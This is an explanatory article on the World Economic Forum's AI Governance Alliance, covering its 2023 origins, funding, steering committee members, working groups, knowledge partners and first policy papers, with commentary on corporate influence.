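# The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance: steering committee, members and working tracks

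## What the Alliance is and how it began

The AI Governance Alliance is a voluntary body that the World Economic Forum launched in June 2023 to give guidance on generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code. Its participants come from companies, governments, universities and civil society groups. It holds meetings and publishes papers, but it cannot make rules for anyone. The Forum now calls it the AI Global Alliance, keeping the abbreviation AIGA.

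### The Forum

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit foundation based in Geneva. Klaus Schwab, a business professor, founded it in 1971, and it is best known for its meeting of executives and politicians each January in the Swiss resort of Davos. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* lists six offices and 11 "centres", which are in effect departments for subjects such as cybersecurity, health or energy. The Forum has more than 1,000 staff, according to the report's chapter on its institutional framework.

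Companies pay for most of this. They join as members or partners, for a fee that rises with the level of involvement they want. In 2014 the Forum put the price of its top tier, the strategic partners, at 600,000 Swiss francs a year. Shortly before the Davos meeting of January 2020, Swissinfo's *Ten questions about the World Economic Forum* put the contributions of partners and members at more than 300 million francs, citing the Forum's annual report. The number of partners has since grown, from 845 in the fiscal year in which the Alliance began, according to the Forum's *Our core functions*, to 973 in 2025–2026, according to its *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures*. The Forum also receives money from meeting registrations and donations.

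An organization that depends on company fees has an obvious reason to avoid displeasing companies, which is relevant when reading its papers on how to govern them. That incentive alone doesn't show that any particular paper is too lenient.

The Forum spends the money mostly on convening people and publishing. Its initiatives typically bring together people from government, business, academia and civil society to work on one problem, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum calls this approach "multistakeholder", meaning that everyone with a stake takes part in one process, instead of states negotiating only with each other. One of its groups lets chief information security officers share good practice, and another part of the Forum publishes the annual *Global Risks Report*. The Alliance is one of these initiatives, and most of its work would be familiar to anyone who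 has taken part in another.

### From a summit to an alliance

The Alliance grew out of "Responsible AI Leadership: A Global Summit on Generative AI", a meeting in San Francisco on 26–28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was held at the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works on new technologies and how to govern them. The Forum opened the first such centre in San Francisco in 2017 and soon added others in Japan and India, according to the World Economic Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025). The San Francisco centre was in the Presidio, a former army post that is now a park, and much of what followed the meeting used the Presidio name.

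The Forum hosted the summit with AI Commons, a non-profit whose supporters include AI practitioners, academics and NGOs. The four co-chairs were Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of LinkedIn; Pascale Fung, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; and Amir Banifatemi, a director of AI Commons. In the announcement that followed, *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), Schwab urged action before "the window of opportunity for guiding the technology closes".

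Some of the participants' proposals were fairly concrete. They discussed labels showing where content came from, and clearer statements from developers about what their models cannot do and what data they use. They also discussed audits and "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Other proposals concerned access, such as new resource centres through which people could share data and computing power. Participants also wanted a shared terminology, because in early 2023 people in the same room could mean quite different things by "open" or "safe".

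On 14 June 2023 the Forum published the result as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023), a set of 30 voluntary recommendations. According to the Forum's English page for them, over 100 people attended the summit. The recommendations included disclosing where AI is in use, making content traceable to its origin, and being more transparent generally. According to the Irish Computer Society's *WEF Publishes Recommendations on Generative AI* (2023), they also covered more international cooperation on regulation and work to improve the public's understanding of AI.

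The Forum launched the Alliance the next day, 15 June. In its launch release, the World Economic Forum (2023) said the Alliance's main aim was to "formulate and implement practical recommendations" on how to design, build and release generative AI responsibly. The Alliance neither runs nor regulates AI systems, so the companies and governments whose people take part would have to implement any recommendations themselves. The release also listed three priority areas (safe systems, sustainable applications and resilient regulation), which became the first working groups.

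Senior executives from four companies publicly supported the launch. Brad Smith of Microsoft called the Alliance an important place to connect industry, governments and civil society. Kent Walker of Google looked forward to "21st-century frameworks for 21st-century technologies". Nick Clegg of Meta stressed openness and said that powerful technologies should not develop only behind closed doors in Silicon Valley. Gary Cohn of IBM said his company looked forward to contributing its expertise.

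People often describe these four companies as the Alliance's first backers, which is accurate in the sense that they publicly endorsed it. None of their four statements mentions money or commits a company to change how it builds or releases a model. Cohn's came closest to an offer of work, and IBM did follow it up. The cover of the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), one of the Alliance's first papers, credits IBM Consulting as collaborator. The Forum presented the Alliance as a meeting of private, public and civil society interests, yet the only outsiders quoted in the release represent four large American technology companies.

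Jeremy Jurgens, the managing director then in charge of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, gave the Forum's case for setting up another body in *We must come together to ensure an AI future that works*. He called the efforts already under way at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the joint trade and technology council of the EU and the United States promising but insufficient. He argued that generative AI was developing too fast and reaching too far, and that dealing with it would take public and private bodies working together across borders. This is a decent argument for bringing companies into the discussion, but a weaker one for a new body, because Jurgens did not explain why the existing ones could not have brought the companies in themselves.

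By October 2023 the Forum had turned the launch language into four strategic goals, which it set out in *Charting a course for ethical AI governance*:

- to cover generative AI from development through to its use in different industries;
- to feed what the working groups learn into national and international policy;
- to draw on expertise from business, government, academia and civil society;
- to produce up-to-date knowledge and build consensus on safety guardrails.

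The list does not include checking whether anyone follows the resulting advice. In November the Forum returned to San Francisco for an AI Governance Summit, which brought together more than 200people from inside and outside the Alliance. Its announcement of the event, *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023), traces both the Presidio Recommendations and the Alliance to the April meeting.

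### Its place inside the Forum

The Alliance was originally part of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The September 2026 chapter of the Forum's annual report on initiatives lists it under the Centre for AI Excellence but does not say when it moved. The network of Fourth Industrial Revolution centres is now part of a different department, the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation.

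The department that runs the Alliance is separate from the similarly named European Centre for AI Excellence in Paris. The World Economic Forum (2025) announced the Paris centre in February 2025, with VivaTech, the organizer of a large technology fair, as its partner. The centre was to join the Fourth Industrial Revolution network.

Cathy Li heads the Centre for AI Excellence and oversees the Alliance, according to her Forum biography, *Cathy Li*. She was a partner at GroupM, the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, before joining the Forum in 2018, where she served as head of AI, data and metaverse. The biography doesn't give the date she took charge of the Alliance. Jurgens spoke for the Alliance on the Forum's behalf at the launch, and he still sits on the Forum's Managing Board.

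Li is a member of the Forum's Executive Committee. Alois Zwinggi, the president and chief executive, leads the Managing Board, and a Board of Trustees oversees the whole foundation. Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug maker Roche co-chair the trustees for now. Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reported that the trustees voted on 4 December 2026 to offer the chair to Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, who is to start in the second half of March.

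The annual report lists Julie Sweet, the chief executive of Accenture, among the trustees of the World Economic Forum, which hosts the Alliance. Accenture is also one of the two firms that helped write the Alliance's first papers, though nothing suggests that Sweet was involved in them.

### Legal nature and money

*About the AI Global Alliance* describes the Alliance as an initiative of the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence. Despite its name, there is no sign of a treaty or signed pledge.

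The Alliance is almost certainly a programme inside the World Economic Forum with no legal personality of its own. The best evidence is in the notes to the Forum's accounts for the year to June 2026, which list the separate entities the Forum controls. These are World Economic Forum LLC, World Economic Forum Japan, and three foundations, for young leaders, local groups of young people and social entrepreneurs. The Alliance is not on the list. If it is a programme of the Forum, then the Forum employs its staff and signs its contracts. The Forum also holds the copyright in the *Presidio AI Framework*.

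Neither the launch release nor the Alliance's own page contains or mentions a charter setting out what members owe the Alliance and what they may decide. They also give no voting rules, budget or commitments that members accept on joining. The Forum may well keep terms of reference for internal use, but the release and the page do not explain how the Alliance settles disagreements or whether it ever votes.

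The Alliance's funding is just as hard to trace. The notes to the accounts give no figure for it. Donors can restrict a gift to a particular purpose, so a company or philanthropy could in principle pay for AI work specifically, but the notes do not show whether any has. Partner firms also contribute their employees' time, so some of the cost does not appear in the Forum's books as cash. The notes mention internal functions that check whether partners and members are suitable and review project activities. These functions cover the whole Forum, and Forum staff do the checking.

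The papers don't bind anyone either, including the people who worked on them. The Forum prints a standard disclaimer in its publications, including the *Presidio AI Framework*. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) has a version stating that the findings come from a collaborative process that the Forum "facilitated and endorsed", but do not necessarily represent its views or those of all its members and partners. Nobody can therefore hold Microsoft, for example, to a sentence in an Alliance paper just because a Microsoft employee helped to draft it. This probably also makes the papers easier to write, since no company's lawyers need to defend every line.

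Some other Forum initiatives involve firmer commitments than the Alliance does. According to the Forum's list of initiatives, companies in its First Movers Coalition use their combined purchasing power to signal demand for the technologies that a net-zero economy needs. In an AI equivalent, companies might promise to buy only models that had passed an agreed test. The Alliance's founding documents contain no comparable commitment.

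### Bodies with similar names

The AI Alliance and the Partnership on AI are both separate from the Forum. IBM and Meta, which both endorsed the Forum's initiative in June 2023, launched the AI Alliance that December. It describes itself as an international community of developers, researchers and organizations that promotes open AI, and it has working groups on safety tools and on policy advocacy. The Partnership on AI is an independent non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016.

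### The parts

A steering committee of senior figures from companies, governments and universities guides the Alliance's work. The Alliance has more than 600 members from over 500 organizations, and most take part on behalf of an employer. Working groups, each focused on one subject, write the papers. There were three groups at the start, and the Forum has since added more lines of work. Knowledge partners supply the groups with staff and research and are named on the papers. IBM and Accenture filled that role for the first papers, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*. When a partner organization lends an employee to a project, the Forum credits that person as a project fellow. The Forum's staff, now in the Centre for AI Excellence, run the Alliance from day to day and publish its papers.

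## The steering committee and the members

### What the committee may do

According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024), which collects the Alliance's first three papers, the steering committee gives guidance on the "overall direction" of the Alliance and its working groups. On *Our Partners*, a newer page on the Alliance's website, the Forum describes a narrower task, in which the committee's members "advise on and review the outputs" of the Alliance.

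Taken literally, these are different jobs. A committee that guides the overall direction could ask for a new working group, for example on military AI, or have the Alliance drop a subject. A committee that reviews outputs can ask for changes to a paper, but it has little say over what the Alliance studies, because it sees the paper after other people have chosen the subject and probably written a draft. Neither wording gives the committee the power to approve or stop a paper.

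The changes in wording look more like loose drafting than a series of decisions, so the newer wording probably doesn't mean that the Forum cut the committee's powers. In its annual report of September 2026, the Forum went back to the older verb and wrote that the committee "guides" the Alliance's work.

There is no public evidence of minutes, a meeting schedule or a vote, and the committee is not known to have blocked a paper. The first two papers thank working group members for commenting on drafts but don't mention the committee doing so. Committee members may well confer in private, for example at Davos.

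The Forum picks the members itself. In August 2023 it chose Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, for the committee, which then had ten members, according to Emirates 24|7's *World Economic Forum selects Omar Al Olama for Steering Committee*. Six of the ten came from companies, two were ministers and two were academics. The Forum does not appear to have published how it chooses members, how long they serve or who can remove them.

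### Who sits on it

By January 2024 the committee had 17 members: 11 from companies, three ministers and three academics. In November 2026 the Forum's page listed 15 members: 10 from companies, three ministers and two academics. The table gives each person's post as the Forum showed it.

| Sector | Member | Post | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Nick Clegg | President, global affairs, Meta | Yes | No |
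| Company | Gary Cohn | Vice-chairman, IBM | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Orit Gadiesh | Chairman, Bain & Company | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Joel Kaplan | Chief global affairs officer, Meta | No | Yes |
| Company | Daphne Koller | Founder and chief executive, Insitro | Yes | No |
| Company | Thomas Kurian | Chief executive, Google Cloud | No | Yes |
| Company | Anna Makanju | Vice-president, global affairs, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
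| Company | Durga Malladi | Senior vice-president, Qualcomm | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Andrew Ng | Founder, DeepLearning.AI | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Sabastian Niles | President and chief legal officer, Salesforce | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Brad Smith | Vice-chair and president, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder and chief executive, Inflection AI | Yes | No |
| Company | Kent Walker | President, global affairs, Google | Yes | Yes |
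| Government | Omar Sultan Al Olama | Minister of state for AI, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
| Government | Paula Ingabire | Minister of ICT, Rwanda | Yes | Yes |
| Government | Josephine Teo | Minister for communications and information, Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| University | Sadie Creese | Professor of cybersecurity, Oxford | Yes | Yes |
| University | Lynne Parker | Associate vice-chancellor, Tennessee | Yes | No |
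| University | Xue Lan | Professor and dean, Tsinghua | Yes | Yes |

Clegg, Koller, Parker and Suleyman left the committee between the two lists. Suleyman had moved from Inflection to Microsoft in March 2024. Kaplan replaced Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs in early 2025 and also took his place on the committee, which suggests that Meta's seat belongs in practice to the company. No one replaced the members from Inflection and the University of Tennessee. The other newcomer, Kurian, gave Google a second seat.

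The page is partly out of date. Kaplan's name means that someone at the Forum edited it in 2025 or later, but it still uses the old name of Teo's ministry, which Singapore renamed in July 2024. It also calls Cohn vice-chairman of IBM in the list and vice-president under a quotation from him. The page is decent evidence of whom the Forum counts as a member, but poor evidence of anyone's current job. It also describes the committee as made up of "organizations pioneering AI inventions", which doesn't fit the three ministers and two professors on it.

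All three ministers come from fairly small countries. Nobody on either list represents the government of the United States or China, or any EU institution or member state. Al Olama called his seat a chance to share the UAE's experience and show off what had worked there. In its release for the first papers, the World Economic Forum (2024) quoted Ingabire as saying that Rwanda wanted to ensure that it and its region "do not play catch up". She also announced plans for a summit in Rwanda to work out a common African strategy on AI. Membership also gives Rwanda regular access to Microsoft and Google, which is valuable for a country of its size even if the committee decides nothing.

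Neither list includes a civil society group, a trade union, an international organization or a company that mainly buys AI, such as a bank or a hospital group. OpenAI, Google and Meta have seats, but Anthropic does not, and neither does any Chinese AI company. The Forum may have invited them and been turned down, so their absence doesn't show that it excluded them.

The absence of civil society from the committee is harder to reconcile with the Forum's promises. In the foreword to the January 2024 papers, two Forum executives and their counterparts at IBM and Accenture called it vital to give people usually left out of these discussions "a seat at the table". The working groups have done better, as their members included people from Creative Commons, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

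### The Global AI Action Alliance

The Forum previously ran a broader AI committee as part of the Global AI Action Alliance (GAIA), which it launched in January 2021. GAIA brought together more than 100 companies, governments, international organizations, non-profits and academics. Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy, co-chaired GAIA's steering committee, according to the World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021). VentureBeat reported at the launch that the committee also included the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, then general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation. Henrietta Fore, the head of UNICEF, was also a member, according to the Forum's press release, which Finextra republished as *World Economic Forum launches global alliance for responsible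 AI*.

GAIA had more practical aims than writing papers. The release mentions a certification mark for responsible AI systems, exchanges between legislators and the use of AI to widen access to justice. GAIA also planned a youth council. Cheney (2021) reports in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation* that Dhar said AI technologies were "in too few hands to shape our common future" and wanted to see concrete projects within a year. GAIA's funding was easier to trace than the current Alliance's. VentureBeat reported that $500,000 came from the McGovern Foundation, which was one co-chair's organization.

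GAIA's committee also sounds stronger on paper, because the fact sheet describes it as overseeing the alliance. But the press release for the same launch describes it as guiding the alliance, which is another reason not to read much into the Forum's choice of verbs.

It isn't clear what became of GAIA. The Forum does not seem to have announced its end, but the Forum's annual reports for 2024–2025 and 2025–2026 do not list GAIA among its AI initiatives. In the June 2023 launch release for the current Alliance, the Forum wrote that the Alliance "expands on the existing framework", without naming the framework. GAIA probably either lapsed or had its remaining parts merged into the new body. IBM kept a leading role, but the union leader and the UN agencies are not on the new committee, and the Forum has not publicly explained the difference.

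VentureBeat also mentions an earlier Global AI Council, from 2019, whose members included Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The Forum therefore set up at least three high-level AI groups, including GAIA, in about four years.

### Joining and taking part

At the 2023 launch, the Forum invited businesses, academics and regulators to contribute, but it does not seem to have published any criteria for joining. Its general page for organizations that want to work with it, *Get your organization involved, help shape the future*, simply asks them to get in touch.

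Judging by members' own announcements, membership seems to come by invitation or negotiation, and there is no sign of a standard application. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, wrote that the Forum had "selected" it (Leoni, 2023, *AI Governance Alliance*). Tony Gaffney, the head of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, joined as part of a wider deal that also gave the Forum access to the institute's research, according to CIO Influence.

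Neither the Forum nor these members mention a fee for the Alliance. It is unclear whether a company can join without also paying to be a Forum partner. Non-profits and ministries probably pay nothing.

Members' obligations are also vague, at least compared with GAIA's. Organizations that joined GAIA had to commit to its mission, name one or more executives for its working groups, and nominate someone for secondment to the Forum's AI team, according to Synapse's *WEF Launches Global AI Action Alliance* (2021). The current Alliance has published no comparable terms, although IBM lent it staff for the first papers.

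Members mostly take part in discussions and comment on drafts. *IST joins the World Economic Forum’s AI Governance Alliance* (2023) describes the experience of one non-profit, the Institute for Security and Technology. Its chief trust officer, Steve Kelly, sat in the working group on safe systems, where he contributed to discussions on how to release models safely and what guardrails they need. Credo AI was active in all three original working groups. The groups' first papers drew on interviews and workshops as well as members' comments.

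Members get contacts and some influence over the papers, and companies also get publicity. In July 2026 an AI engineering company called Altimetrik joined the Centre for AI Excellence, the department that runs the Alliance. Its chief executive called this an opportunity to "help shape the global agenda on enterprise AI" (Salivio, 2026, *Altimetrik joins World Economic Forum AI excellence centre*). Another executive said the company was proud to bring its product, ALTi AIOS, to the conversation. Some members therefore come partly to sell things, though there is nothing improper about this.

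### Summits and retreats

Members have met in person mainly in San Francisco. The AI Governance Summit of 13–15 November 2023 was the first large gathering after the launch. According to the World Economic Forum's announcement, participants discussed whether developers should release powerful models openly and asked for clearer definitions before anyone settled the question. They also called for an international framework for governing AI and for poorer countries to get more access to data, cloud services and computing power. Kelly was "heartened by the quality of discourse". Li (2024), in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*, wrote that the summit had helped lay the groundwork for the papers published two months later.

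After that, the Alliance met around a broader event, the Forum's yearly Global Technology Retreat. The timeline on the World Economic Forum's page about the Alliance lists one retreat in May 2024 and another in June 2025, the second held together with a meeting of the Alliance's community. According to *Our Organization*, a chapter of the Forum's 2024–2025 annual report, the retreat is for exchanging ideas and forming partnerships, and it lets regulators talk to the people building new technology. The timeline runs to June 2026 but lists only reports and no general meeting after June 2025, though it may be incomplete.

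The Forum drew up a list of "takeaways" from the November 2023 summit, but the announcement doesn't record who agreed with which point.

### How many members there are

The Alliance has grown, though it is hard to know by how much. In January 2024 the Forum counted more than 250 members from over 200 organizations on six continents. By June 2025 the number of organizations had passed 500, according to the annual report.

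Two of the Forum's current pages give different, undated membership figures. The page with the timeline lists 603 members from more than 500 organizations, while the Alliance's home page, *AI Global Alliance*, lists more than 1,200 individual members from over 600 organizations. The lower figure fits the annual report's count for mid-2025, so it is probably older, and the Forum may have kept adding reports to the timeline without updating the number above it.

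Even so, the two figures imply that the number of people roughly doubled while the number of organizations rose by only about a fifth. Existing members may have sent more staff as the Alliance took on new subjects, or the Forum may have started counting people it used to leave out. The World Economic Forum's *Initiatives*, a page covering everything the Centre for AI Excellence does, mentions only "400+ public and private partners". Both of the other pages give a higher number for the Alliance alone, so "partner" presumably has a narrower meaning there.

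None of these counts is broken down by sector, so readers cannot work out what share of the members are companies.

### Do companies have too much weight?

Critics worry that bodies like this one let companies help write the rules for their own products. Large companies can afford to send people to every working group, while a small non-profit may have one person to spare. The companies also know the technology best, so the group tends to adopt their framing of a problem. Governments may then mistake the result for a consensus across society, because the process was open to everyone in principle.

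Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made a related argument in 2020, when she called for a global alliance to take power back from large technology firms and defend democracy. VentureBeat recalled this in its article on GAIA. She wasn't writing about GAIA, and the current Alliance didn't exist yet, but a body in which those firms hold the most seats is close to the opposite of what she wanted. The Alliance's paper on governance cites a later article of hers on corporate transparency. The Forum is open about how much it relies on companies. It describes its corporate partners as "the driving force behind the Forum's programmes" on a general page about them, also called *Our Partners*.

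The Forum responds that guidance works better when the people who must use it have helped to write it. The Alliance's governance paper argues that countries will adopt international standards widely only if they reflect global participation. Dhar defended GAIA more bluntly in 2021, telling VentureBeat that his side put shared decision-making ahead of "corralling the behavior of tech companies" and that bringing the elite and the marginalized together would change the balance of power between them.

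This argument is reasonable, and the membership of the working groups partly supports it. The group on business use had members from the bank UBS, PepsiCo and the company that runs most IKEA stores, which all have to make AI work in an ordinary business. Advice on releasing models safely is also likely to be more practical if people who release models have read it.

The argument is much weaker for the steering committee. Companies held 65% of the seats in January 2024 and 67% in November 2026. Six of the 15 members on the later list work for companies that develop large AI models (two from Google and one each from IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The governance paper calls for involving civil society and "impacted communities", on the grounds that a process without them is less legitimate. Both committees fall short of that standard. Dhar's defence doesn't justify their makeup either, since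 it depends on including marginalized people.

If the committee only comments on drafts, its company majority can do little harm, especially as no government has to follow the papers. The problem is more serious if the committee also influences the choice of subjects, because nobody outside would notice a paper that the Alliance never wrote. The three ministers could also take the committee's views straight into their own governments' policy.

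Other bodies have included the missing groups. The OECD's list of participants in its expert group on AI includes people from IBM and Microsoft, two delegates from its trade union advisory committee, and Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who came through a civil society council. These advisory bodies gave unions and campaigners a standing way to join the group. For a union leader to sit on the Alliance's committee, the Forum would have to choose one, as it did in 2021.

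## The three original working groups and their knowledge partners

The Forum set up one working group for each of the three priority areas it had named at the launch. Each group had a consultancy as its knowledge partner, and each published its first paper on 18 January 2024, during the Davos meeting. The Forum also collected the papers in one series, with a glossary and a short description of each group's purpose.

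### Safe Systems and Technologies

In the collected series, the World Economic Forum says this group's task is to build consensus on the technical safeguards developers need while building and releasing a model, and to define who is accountable at each stage of the model's life. In November 2023, Leoni described it as the group for chief science officers and "AI producers", the people who build models. Its knowledge partner was IBM Consulting.

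The group's paper, the *Presidio AI Framework*, starts from the complaint that nobody had a full picture of a generative model's life, from the first data to daily use. The World Economic Forum divides that life into phases. A developer gathers data, builds a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) and releases it. Someone then adapts the model to a particular task and builds it into an application. The paper distinguishes four kinds of actor:

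- model creators, who design, build and release the model;
- model adapters, who tailor it to a task;
- model users, who work with it directly through the creator's interface;
- application users, who reach it through somebody else's product.

A person typing into ChatGPT is a model user, while a customer asking a bank's chatbot about a mortgage is an application user.

The paper highlights two safeguards for each of three phases. While building a model, developers should red-team it and train it on people's ratings of its answers. At release, they should document its data and limits and restrict what others may do with it, for example through a licence. Those who adapt the model should watch for "drift", where its output gets worse or stranger over time, and consider watermarking what it produces. The paper acknowledges that red teaming can miss risks nobody has thought of, human ratings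 can introduce new biases, and paraphrasing a text can remove its watermark.

"Shift-left" is a software engineering term for moving tests and safeguards to an earlier point, which is further left on a timeline. The paper applies this to each handover. Creators should deal with risks while building the model, and with more of them at release, so that adapters and users don't inherit the problem. Adapters should do the same before they put the model into an application. The paper's best example is personal data. If someone has a legal right to have their information deleted, the creator may have to retrain the whole model, and an adapter will struggle to keep the information out of the answers, so it is much cheaper to deal with this early.

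The argument is sound but incomplete, because a creator can't foresee every use of a general model, so some safeguards have to come late. The paper also sets no thresholds, so a company could say it follows the framework after a week of red teaming or a year. The group promised a longer list of safeguards and a checklist for applying them.

The paper describes five levels of access, from models that never leave the company to models whose every component is public. More openness makes it easier for outsiders to inspect a model and to misuse it. The paper doesn't take a side on how open models should be.

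### Responsible Applications and Transformation

This group's remit is to assess uses of generative AI across industries, including their effects on business models and their wider consequences. In the launch release, the World Economic Forum called the area "Sustainable applications and transformation". By November 2023, "responsible" had replaced "sustainable", and the Forum does not appear to have explained why. According to Leoni, the group was for leaders from companies, government, civil society and universities. IBM Consulting was also the knowledge partner for this group.

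The World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024) is the group's paper, and it is written for executives. Its core is a method for choosing "use cases", which are particular jobs for AI such as drafting replies to customers. In the collected series, the World Economic Forum describes three "evaluation gates" that a proposal should pass, in any order:

- Business impact: does the use fit the organization's goals, and is generative AI the best tool for it? It might speed up existing work, let people do things that used to require special skills, or solve problems that people have so far been unable to solve.
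- Operational readiness: does the organization have suitable data, staff and computing power? It also needs a way to trace where the model and its data came from, collect users' feedback and assign responsibility.
- Investment strategy: should the organization use an open model, buy one or build its own? Can it reuse the result elsewhere, and can it afford to comply with the law?

For the uses that pass, the paper recommends shared responsibility across departments, open communication, a plan for spreading successful uses, and early involvement of personnel managers. It also discusses the harms of lost jobs (especially clerical jobs, which women have traditionally held), false output, and energy use.

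According to the paper's summary, organizations weigh benefits against these harms after selecting a use, which is an odd order. The readiness gate includes some risk management, but a company could pick a project for its revenue and only then consider whose jobs it would eliminate. This order fits poorly with shift-left, which the other IBM-supported paper recommended on the same day.

### Resilient Governance and Regulation

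This group studies public policy. Its remit is to analyse how countries govern AI, help their rules work together ("regulatory interoperability"), and promote fair access to AI around the world. Leoni said it brings together public officials and regulators. Accenture, another large consultancy, was its partner.

The group's 2024 World Economic Forum paper, *Generative AI Governance*, sorts national approaches into four types. Its example of a risk-based approach, which grades systems by the harm they could do, is the EU's AI Act, then a provisional agreement. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are rules-based, with detailed requirements. Canada's voluntary code sets out principles and leaves companies to interpret them. Japan's guidelines name the outcomes companies should achieve without prescribing how. All four types have drawbacks. For example, detailed rules can be rigid and expensive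 to follow, while principles are hard to enforce. The paper notes that countries mix these types in practice.

It then sets out two disputes without settling them: whether policy should focus on long-term existential risks or present harms, and whether open or closed models are safer. It mainly recommends international coordination. The paper argues that without such coordination, the world could split into incompatible regulatory blocs, and complying with all of them would be prohibitively expensive. It calls for compatible technical standards and flexible tools such as "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision.

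In the part on access, the World Economic Forum cites a 2023 study in which 114 of 193 countries, almost all in the Global South, had no national AI strategy. It warns that poorer countries could end up supplying cheap digital labour or merely consuming the technology.

### Who answers for a harmful output?

If a bank adapts a model released by a developer for a chatbot, and the chatbot gives a customer false advice that costs them money, it may be unclear who is responsible. All three groups have something to contribute to that question, but none of them answers it.

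Under the safety group's paper, the developer should have tested the model and documented its weaknesses, and the bank should have read that documentation, assessed the risks of its own use and added safeguards. If the developer hid a known fault, or the bank ignored a clear warning, the framework helps to show who failed. But the World Economic Forum doesn't say how to divide the blame if both did a mediocre job. It says only that unexpected behaviour could have legal consequences for the creator or the adapter, and that accountability becomes less clear as models become more open.

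The business group's paper is about what happens inside the bank. It says that organizations "will be held responsible for the outcomes of their AI technology", which here would mean the bank, and recommends that legal, technical and personnel staff share oversight. It doesn't discuss whether the bank could recover its losses from the developer.

Whether the customer can sue, and whom, is a legal question for the governance group. Its paper lists the division of responsibility between these actors as an open problem and refers the reader to the Presidio paper in a footnote. The Presidio paper, in turn, leaves regulation to the governance paper.

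This division of labour is partly fair, since only legislatures and courts can settle liability and the papers were a first attempt. But the safety group was supposed to define accountability at each stage, and it got only as far as listing tasks.

### What a knowledge partner does

The series uses the term "knowledge partner" without defining it. John Granger of IBM Consulting and Paul Daugherty of Accenture signed the foreword with Li and Jurgens. According to the foreword, the Forum leads the Alliance "in collaboration with" the two firms. TUM, whose professor Urs Gasser was in the governance group, describes the Forum and the two firms as leading it together. In the release for the papers, the World Economic Forum (2024) quoted Gary Cohn calling IBM "the knowledge partner for this paper series", which leaves out Accenture.

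The Presidio paper's credits, which take up three of its 15 pages, are more informative than any of these phrases. They list three Forum employees first, Li, Benjamin Larsen and Supheakmungkol Sarin, and then seven project fellows, all from IBM, including two vice-presidents and a "distinguished engineer". The Forum then thanks 61 members of the working group, who "spent numerous hours" giving feedback on drafts. The acknowledgements end with ten more Forum employees, two senior IBM executives and the design and editing team.

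In practice, the partner lends the Forum a project team. The fellows presumably did much of the research and drafting, since they outnumbered the Forum's leads by more than two to one and had the technical background. The Forum's biography of Heather Domin, a fellow on the business paper, credits her with "executive and research leadership" on generative AI research as a Forum fellow, which suggests she did more than check facts.

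The firm's name also appears on the cover, but it doesn't take formal responsibility for the text, because the disclaimer in the credits covers IBM and its fellows as well as the 61 members. The three papers contain no mention of a contract, a fee or who chose the fellows.

IBM supplied eight fellows for the business paper, most of them with consulting titles. One of them, Jennifer Kirkwood, also worked on the Presidio paper. Accenture supplied six for the governance paper, four of them with "responsible AI" in their job titles. Accenture was still the governance group's partner for the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, published in October 2024.

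### Who is in the credits

The table sorts the people credited in each paper by type of employer. A few classifications are debatable, such as counting public research institutes with universities and the national Fourth Industrial Revolution centres with governments.

| | Presidio AI Framework | Unlocking Value | Generative AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | IBM Consulting | IBM Consulting | Accenture |
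| Forum staff named as leads or contributors | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Project fellows from the partner | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Working group members | 61 | 90 | 85 |
| – companies | 39 | 62 | 37 |
| – universities and research institutes | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| – non-profits and foundations | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| – trade associations | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| – governments and international bodies | 0 | 7 | 17 |

Company employees made up 64% of the safety group, 69% of the business group and 44% of the governance group. Even the governance group, supposedly for officials and regulators, had more than twice as many company employees as officials. Many of the company employees were lawyers or lobbyists, with titles such as general counsel or head of public policy.

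The safety group's non-profit members included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open language models. Its academics included Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, and Daniela Rus, who runs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. The governance group included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which warns of extinction risks from AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the technology's reliability. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, and officials from UNICEF and Interpol were also members.

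Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic appears on any of the three lists. The safety group did include people from other model builders, namely Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. But OpenAI started the AI boom, so a consensus on safeguards is worth less without it, even though it had a seat on the steering committee.

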